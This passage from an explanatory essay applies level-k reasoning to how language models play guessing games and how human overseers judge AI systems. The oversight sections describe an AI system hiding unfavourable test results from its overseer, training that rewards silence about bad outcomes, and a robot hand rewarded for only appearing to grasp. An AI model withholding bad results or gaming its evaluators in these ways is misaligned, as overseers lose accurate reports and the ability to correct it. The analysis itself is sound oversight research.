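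Dagaev and colleagues conclude that people treated the models much like human opponents. But the volunteers may have expected the models to play differently and not known how to adjust. Facing a cleverer opponent is a reason to guess lower in the guessing game, but in Colonel Blotto it doesn't make clear which states to give up. The incentives were also weak (signed books and lunch with one of the experimenters), and models were only about a tenth of the opponents in the second tournament.

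The paper's title refers to its other finding, that people outperformed the models. Its published scores for the third tournament imply that the average human strategy earned about 238 points and the average model strategy about 175. However, the model average covers 26 models, some of them very small. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 each averaged between 268 and 294, well above the human average, although people took all of the top ten places. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 178. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the tournament doesn't show how later ones would do.

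### How language models play the guessing game

The guesses of 50 by ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 are now out of date. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (October 2025), Kim gave the two-thirds game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Every model played 50 times each against "humans", "other AI models" and "AI models like you". The table gives the median guesses of six of the models.

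| Model | Against humans | Against other AI models | Against AI models "like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |

Twenty-one of the models guessed clearly lower against AI models than against humans, and 12 of those had a median of zero against both kinds of AI opponent. Kim calls this pattern self-awareness and concludes that the models consider themselves more rational than other AI models, and other AI models more rational than people. That label is too strong, because undergraduates also guess lower against trained economists, and nobody takes that as a test of self-awareness. The phrase "like you" may also be enough to prompt equilibrium play, because the textbook argument for zero assumes an opponent who reasons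 exactly as you do. Also, 13 of the 21 models had the same median against both kinds of AI opponent.

On the level-k scale, GPT-5 plays at level 2 (L2) against people and plays the equilibrium against machines. As with human players, a single guess therefore does not measure how far a model can reason.

Some very small models seem unable to reason deeply. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) tested Llama models of five sizes on Nagel's two-thirds game. The smallest, with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), guessed 53 on average, and the largest, with 405 billion, guessed 17.7. In a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of models, and also concludes that a model's size sets its level of reasoning. Teo tried to reproduce the variety of human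 guesses by raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. This recovered some of the spread but not the mixture of levels that produces it in people.

### The textbook answer and the winning answer

Alekseenko and colleagues also gave five newer models 16 versions of the guessing game that earlier researchers had run with people. They described the original players to each model and collected 50 answers per version. The models usually guessed lower than people had. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models are more sophisticated than people and see their competitors as more sophisticated too.

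But a player who predicts other people perfectly will also guess below their average, because the target is a fraction of it. A better test is how close each model came to the winning number, which the table shows for the four games with 18 players where the human average is known. The first two games are Nagel's, and the others are from Grosskopf and Nagel's later experiments.

| | Nagel, target one-half | Nagel, target two-thirds | First-year students, two-thirds | Conference audience, two-thirds |
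|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 27.1 | 36.7 | 29.3 | 19.0 |
| Winning number | 13.5 | 24.5 | 19.5 | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.2 | 14.9 | 23.3 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | 20.4 | 22.0 | 26.1 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.6 | 22.2 | 23.7 | 21.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.0 | 2.8 | 15.9 | 0.7 |

Averaged across games, Claude Sonnet 4's average guess missed the winning number by about 3 points, and the average guesses of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the two GPT models missed by 5 or 6. Llama 4 Maverick played closest to equilibrium and did worst, missing by 12. The average human guess missed by 10, so four of the five models did better than the typical person in the games they entered.

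The same calculation helps explain Kim's results. With the usual human averages of 20 to 35, the winning number in the two-thirds game is between 13 and 23. The newer models' guesses of 20 to 22 against humans are within this range, although they also look like L2 play.

Against other AI models, the newer models' guesses look worse. If Kim's 28 models had all entered their average guesses against "other AI models" in a single contest, the average would have been 8.6 and the winning number about 5.8. The models that answered zero would have lost to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which guessed about 5. Zero is the right answer only if the other models are all good at the game, and many models still on sale in October 2025 were not.

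Describing the opponents can also make a model play too close to the equilibrium, which is zero in the two-thirds game. When Alekseenko and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash that its opponents had scored high on the Cognitive Reflection Test, it guessed 0.4 on average, compared with 24.9 against low scorers. High scorers do guess lower than low scorers, but even the conference audience averaged 19, so a guess near zero would probably have lost.

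Broader evidence suggests that language models overestimate how rational people are. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared several 2024 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, with a large set of real human decisions. The models' simulations and predictions of people were both too rational. Liu, Geng and colleagues add that this resembles how people expect one another to behave, so the models may have picked up a common human mistake.

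In a guessing game, this mistake should lead to guesses that are too low. Llama 4 Maverick guessed too low in all four games in the table, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in three. GPT-4o guessed too high in three of the four, which is consistent with underestimating people. A model's errors in one kind of task therefore can't tell us which way it will err in another.

Alekseenko and colleagues asked each model to choose a number as a player and also told it that it had the same skills and knowledge as its opponents, which makes their results harder to interpret. A model should aim for the winning number if it is trying to win, but for the students' average if it is imitating a typical student. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, has separate tasks for predicting or simulating what a particular person will do and for choosing well on one's own behalf, for instance in guessing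 games against recorded human play.

### Games that the models have already read about

Nagel's game has been in textbooks and on websites for decades, so a model's training data may include students' average guess, about 35, and the guess theorists recommend, zero. The model could then produce a sensible guess from these figures without predicting what the other players will do, but the figures would be of little use in an unfamiliar game.

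In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) chose the 11–20 request game partly because it is less well known. The eight models they tested could generally recite the instructions of classic games that measure levels of reasoning, but not those of the 11–20 game. The researchers ran the game 1,000 times with each model between February and April 2024. All the more advanced models except GPT-3.5 mostly requested 20 or 19, the L0 and L1 choices, while people most often request 17. GPT-4's level of reasoning was lower when the instructions were in Chinese than in English.

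Gao and colleagues matched the human distribution best when they trained GPT-4o further on the published human results, but they think the model was merely copying those results. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had trained on a large amount of human data to imitate people, did not match the human distribution.

The contrast between the two games suggests, but does not prove, that memory helped these early models. The 11–20 game also poses a different problem, because a player has to give up a guaranteed shekel to try for the bonus, and a model may handle that badly for reasons unrelated to memory.

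Another approach is to disguise a familiar game, as Alekseenko and colleagues did by rewriting the guessing game as a television contest in which players put up to 100 stones into a pot. The models' guesses mostly followed the same pattern as before, so the models were not simply responding to the usual wording, though they may still have recognised the game. A separate rewording with synonyms raised GPT-4o mini's average guess in Nagel's two-thirds game from 22.2 to 33.5. An analyst would call that a drop from L2 to L1, but the new wording also explained the target less clearly.

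The two-player guessing game is a useful check because it looks like the famous version but does not require a player to predict the opponent. Alekseenko and colleagues collected 500 answers to it from their five models, and none included the explanation that zero can never lose. GPT-4o mini, for example, worked down from 50 to 33 to 22, as it would in a large group. In Grosskopf and Nagel's experiment with people, only 10 percent of students and 37 percent of a conference audience chose zero. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

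A test can also make the memorised answer useless by changing the opponent. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) does this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model plays four games, including the 11–20 game, against opponents at every level from L0 to L9, and the correct choice is always one level above the opponent's. In one condition, the instructions describe the opponent's reasoning in words. In the other, the model sees only a sample of the opponent's past choices and must infer the level. The second condition is closer to forecasting real people, because their level also has to be inferred.

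## Modelling a human who oversees an AI system

Developers often have a person, called an overseer, judge what an AI system does. A programmer may approve or reject its changes to software, or a rater may score its answers so that the developer can train it further. The overseer usually depends on what the system shows her, and a system trained to win her approval may show her only what she will approve of. She is then in a position like that of a player in an unfamiliar game.

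Calculating how well oversight works requires a model of the person who oversees the AI system. The model must include assumptions about what she knows, how often she makes mistakes, and how she thinks the system chooses what to show her.

### What the model has to assume

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives several reasons why an overseer's ratings may not reflect what she wants. She may see only part of what the system did. She may see all of it but be unable to judge it, as when the system offers a mathematical proof too hard for her to check. Even if she understands everything, she may be unable to put a number on how much she likes it. Developers often get around this last problem by asking her which of two results she prefers.

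To allow for mistakes, many models assume that the overseer is "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that her choices are noisy in the same way as in the quantal response models. Such an overseer can understand the situation correctly and still sometimes choose the wrong action. A level-k overseer, by contrast, responds perfectly to her beliefs, but her beliefs about the other party are too simple.

Camerer and colleagues mention a model by Georg Weizsäcker with one parameter for how precisely a player responds and another for how precisely she thinks others respond. If the first is infinite and the second is zero, she is an L1 player. An overseer with these settings checks everything carefully but assumes that what the system shows or leaves out has nothing to do with winning her approval.

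### A sender who may stay silent

A small disclosure game shows what this mistake leads to. A sender sees a number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. He can reveal it or stay silent, but he cannot lie. A receiver then guesses the number. She loses points equal to the square of her error, and the sender earns points equal to her guess. The sender is in much the same position as a coding system that can either report how many of five tests its program passed or leave the result out.

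When the sender reveals the number, the receiver knows what to guess, so she has to reason about him only when he stays silent. If she thinks senders stay silent at random, she learns nothing from silence and guesses the average, 3. A sender who expects that guess does better by hiding a 1 or a 2. (With a 3 he earns the same either way, so suppose he reveals it.) A receiver who expects senders to do this guesses 1.5 after silence. But a sender who expects 1.5 would rather reveal a 2, so he hides only a 1, and a receiver who expects this guesses 1.

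That is the equilibrium. No sender can gain by staying silent, because silence now gives him away.

The table assigns levels to these guesses on the assumption that L0 senders stay silent at random and L0 receivers guess at random. An L1 sender therefore also expects an average guess of 3.

| Receiver | What she thinks silent senders are hiding | Guess after silence |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Any number | 3 |
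| L2 or L3 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 |
| L4 or higher | 1 | 1 |

In the cognitive hierarchy model, a step-2 receiver is less sceptical. With τ at 1.5, she thinks that 40 percent of senders are at step 0 and 60 percent are at step 1. If step-0 senders stay silent half the time, a sender with a 1 or a 2 is silent with probability 0.8 (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6), and a sender with any higher number is silent with probability 0.2. The average number held by a silent sender is therefore 4.8 / 2.2, or about 2.2.

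In this game, most of a receiver's protection comes from the single insight that senders have a reason to hide bad numbers. If senders hide only a 1, or a 1 and a 2, a receiver who has this insight and reasons no further is never more than half a point off, while one who lacks it always guesses one or two points too high.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

A developer who doubts one overseer's judgement may average the judgements of several. How much this helps depends on the kind of mistakes the overseers make.

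Suppose that senders hide 1 and 2, so the best guess after silence is 1.5. Each overseer's guess is 1.5, plus a mistake b that all of them share, plus a random error of her own with a standard deviation of s. If the random errors are independent and average zero, the expected squared distance between the average of n guesses and the best guess is

b² + s²/n.

The second term shrinks as n grows, and the first does not change. If all the overseers take silence to be random, b is 1.5, the difference between guessing 3 and guessing 1.5. The table sets s at 1 and shows the square root of the formula, which is roughly the size of a typical error.

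| Number of overseers | Random error only | Random error, and all think silence is random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1.57 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 1.51 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.50 |

When overseers vote on approval, adding more of them can make the decision less accurate. If each of 25 overseers has an independent 60 percent chance of judging correctly, the majority is right about 85 percent of the time. If a shared misunderstanding lowers each overseer's chance to 40 percent, the majority is right only about 15 percent of the time, so asking a single overseer would be much more reliable.

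Random errors also fail to cancel when overseers share them, for example because they all read the same misleading summary. If the correlation between any two overseers' errors is 0.2, the typical error in the middle column never falls below 0.45, however many overseers the developer asks.

Random errors can also bias an average when the right answer is at one end of the scale. Suppose every receiver knows that silence means 1, but one in five mistakenly picks a number at random. These errors can only raise the average guess, which becomes 1.4. An experimenter who saw only this average might conclude that the receivers were too trusting, but could avoid that mistake by checking the most common guess, which is still 1.

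### What receivers do in experiments

Receivers in laboratory experiments are often too trusting when senders withhold information. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which senders could choose whether to disclose their private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Receivers' guesses closely followed their stated beliefs, and both suggested that many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had left out.

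Receivers' guesses closely matched their stated beliefs, which matters for the choice of model. Many receivers responded sensibly to a wrong belief about what silence meant, which is the kind of mistake a level-k player makes. If they had understood silence but chosen carelessly, their stated beliefs would have been about right and their guesses scattered.

The senders fit the usual level-k model less well. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and on average their expectations were accurate. This does not contradict the model, because an L2 sender who happens to face mostly L1 receivers would also have accurate beliefs. But the receivers did not predict the senders correctly, and a human overseeing an AI system is in the receiver's position.

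Jin and colleagues limit their conclusion to receivers who do not get repeated feedback. This condition matters because people who find out what the sender withheld each time can learn, without reasoning about senders, that silence usually means bad news.

In other games, senders can send any message, true or false. Suppose the sender again sees a number from 1 to 5, but can now report any number in that range, and wants the receiver to guess exactly one higher than the truth. If he expects her to believe him, he adds 1. If he expects her to subtract 1, he adds 2. Because no message can go above 5, he sends 5 for more than one of the higher numbers.

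| True number | Message if he is honest | Message if he expects her to believe it | Message if he expects her to subtract 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In equilibrium, the receiver can learn at most whether the number is 1 or something higher. A sender who exaggerates by a step or two reveals more. For example, a receiver who knew that the sender was adding 2 could tell a 1 from a 2, and both from anything higher. In level-k models, senders start from the truth and take only a few steps away from it, so these models predict that messages will carry more information than equilibrium allows.

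In *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2006) found that messages carried less information when the two players' interests were further apart, as the standard theory predicts. But senders consistently revealed more, and receivers relied on the messages more, than they would in the most informative equilibrium.

The receivers trusted messages more than they should trust equilibrium senders, but the senders they met were more honest than equilibrium senders would be. Average earnings for both sides were very close to the equilibrium prediction, so the extra trust does not seem to have reduced receivers' earnings much. The evidence on silence is more worrying, because in that case receivers misjudged the senders they actually faced.

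If senders in such games are honest because they dislike lying, we could learn little about a machine from the results. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, tested this explanation with an experiment in which teams made the decisions, and which combined strategic and non-strategic communication. The vast majority of strategic truth-telling about private information matched the best response to what people believed. Much of the honesty in these games may therefore disappear when lying becomes the best response.

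The format of the experiment may matter too. *Cheap Talk Games*, a replication with players in Taiwan, used a game with five possible states and a simpler one with three. Messages again revealed more than equilibrium predicts, but play was closer to equilibrium in the simpler game. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* raises the possibility that the whole pattern is an artefact of the laboratory, including how participants must communicate. This concern is reasonable here because an AI system usually reports to its overseer in ordinary sentences, not by picking a number.

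### Recovering what an overseer wants from mistaken ratings

Ratings based on a false belief can still be useful if the developer knows what the overseer believed. Lang and Forré begin with an example from 2017, in which people rated videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed, from the camera's angle, to be holding it, so people gave it good ratings. If a training program treats these ratings as accurate, it rewards the hand for hovering in front of the ball. A developer who knows that the raters thought they saw a grasp can infer from the same ratings that people value grasping.

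To make this precise, Lang and Forré describe everything the system does in terms of features, which are the things the overseer cares about, such as whether the hand has grasped the ball. Each feature has a weight, R, for how much she values it. The true value of what the system did is

G = Σ (amount of the feature really present) × R,

and her rating is

G_O = Σ (amount of the feature she believes is present) × R.

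The weights are the same in both sums. If the developer knows what she believes each time she sees something, he can infer the weights from her ratings and use them to value what really happened.

This fails when different weights would produce the same ratings. Suppose the robot hand sometimes scratches the table, but no video ever makes the overseer think that it has. Her ratings would be the same whether she minded scratches a lot or not at all, so nobody can learn the weight from them. Lang and Forré call the model of her beliefs "complete" when her beliefs about what she sees vary enough to rule out every such case, and they prove that her ratings then determine the true values. Completeness requires that, for any bad feature that can occur, she could see something that would make her believe it was there, though she does not have to notice every scratch.

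It also helps if the developer knows something about her values in advance. In one of their examples, a hand moves around a grid of four squares and can press a button. The overseer watches from below, so she can't tell a scene from its upside-down mirror image. She might value pressing the button at +1 in one scene and −1 in its mirror image. These values would always cancel in her ratings, so the developer could never detect them. The problem disappears if the developer can assume that she doesn't care which way up the scene is.

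The theory describes what the overseer believes but not why. A level-k model could explain this. In the disclosure game, the only feature is the number. Suppose the overseer gives it a weight of 1, so she rates a revealed 4 as 4. When the sender reveals nothing, she gives a rating of 3 if she thinks silence is random and 1.5 if she thinks senders hide a 1 or a 2.

A developer who looks only at silent cases and assumes the wrong level will misread her values. If she rates silence at 1.5 because she is sceptical, but he assumes she took the hidden number to be 3, he will conclude that her weight is 0.5 and that she cares half as much as she does. If she rates silence at 3 because she is naive, but he assumes she took the number to be 1.5, he will conclude that she cares twice as much as she does. He could correct these errors by looking at her ratings of revealed numbers, which show the weight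 directly. Once he knows the weight, he can also use her rating of silence to work out what she thinks silence means, and therefore roughly her level.

Lang and Forré's paper is purely theoretical. For practical use, they suggest having a large AI model stand in for the overseer's beliefs, for instance by instructing it to think like a typical human evaluator or by using an earlier, less capable version. They describe this as the most speculative part of their proposal. One reason for doubt is that language models tend to assume people are more rational than they are, so the stand-in might be more sceptical about silence than a real overseer would be.

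### Nobody seems to have measured an overseer's level

*Bounded Reasoning: Cognitive Hierarchy in Human-versus-AI Cyber Defense*, a paper from October 2026, models a human defending a computer network against an automated attacker. It places the human at level 1 and the attacker at level 0. This level-0 attacker learns by trial and error instead of choosing at random, but it does not reason about the defender.

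However, the paper assigns these levels because it treats the human as the more sophisticated player, and it states that people's recorded moves need not be level-1 play. The assumption is also an odd one to use for oversight, because a level-1 defender is right only if the attacker ignores her, and an overseer's main difficulty may be a system whose behaviour depends on how she judges it.

No study appears to have measured the level at which people reason when they oversee an AI system. In the guessing games and the request game, players faced other players, and in the disclosure experiments, receivers faced human senders. In the few experiments where people played against language models, the people competed with the models rather than judging them. Any figure for an overseer's level is therefore an assumption based on a different situation.

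### Whether the laboratory results carry over

Overseers will probably do better than people in a first encounter, because they may have the communication, practice and feedback that the experimenters withheld. Training enabled most students in the guessing games to find the equilibrium, and a good argument from a team-mate can change a person's level. Overseers can also use tools. Lang and Forré cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which critiques written by a language model helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed.

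The argument from experience may not hold when the AI system changes, though. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2010) write in *Strategic Thinking* that learning tends strongly towards equilibrium when players have plenty of experience with perfectly analogous games. An overseer may have approved a thousand reports from one system, but its replacement may leave out different things.

The overseer also learns little from experience unless she finds out when she was wrong, and a naive overseer may never find out. Suppose she investigates any report she rates below 2. If she takes silence to mean 3, she never investigates a silent report, so she never finds out whether 3 was right. An overseer who takes silence to mean 1.5 investigates every silent report and soon learns what was left out. Checking a random sample of silent reports would give the naive overseer this feedback.

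The system, meanwhile, may get feedback all the time. Crawford and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning, where a player repeats whatever has worked before, the player doesn't need to know that there is a game. If silence gets a rating of 3 and revealing a 1 gets a rating of 1, training on those ratings will favour silence about bad results, even if the system has no theory of the overseer's level of reasoning.

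A team helps only if its members discuss their judgments, because ten people who vote separately can all make the same mistake. Someone in the discussion also has to point out that silence may be deliberate. A tool that looks for flaws gives the overseer a second source of information, but she then has to decide what it means when the tool reports none.

Overseers are also busy. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a person who has to use an AI system for her own work while giving it permission to act, checking its accuracy, judging whether each step is safe, and predicting its consequences.

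A person overseeing an AI system would have to read an enormous amount, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that good oversight needs slow, deliberate thinking, while people often judge quickly and by rules of thumb. If people take another step of reasoning only when it seems worth the effort, an overseer with hundreds of approvals to get through will often stop early, even if she could reason well about any one of them.

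These doubts are a reason to assume a low-level overseer as a precaution. If a procedure still works when she takes silence to be random, it doesn't depend on her working out why the system is silent. But a low level is not the worst case for every kind of mistake. The table shows the typical error of each guess after silence, for each actual reason for the senders' silence.

| Guess after silence | Silence is random | Senders hide 1 and 2 | Senders hide only 1 |
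|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (L1) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 (L2 or L3) | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 (L4 or higher) | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0 |

The naive receiver does worst when senders hide bad news, but best when they have nothing to hide. A system may leave something out only because its report has to be short, and an overseer who takes every omission as a sign of a hidden problem will reject a lot of good work. Assuming that the overseer reasons at a low level is therefore a cautious way to estimate missed problems, but not false alarms. A developer who worries about both would also have to test the procedure with a sceptical overseer.

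Sometimes a developer can avoid the choice by changing the game. If the coding system has to report all its test results, and something other than the system checks that it does, the overseer has no omissions to interpret, and an L1 overseer reads the results as well as an L4 does. This works only for information that the developer thought to ask for. If the system doesn't mention something else, the overseer still has to decide what the omission means.
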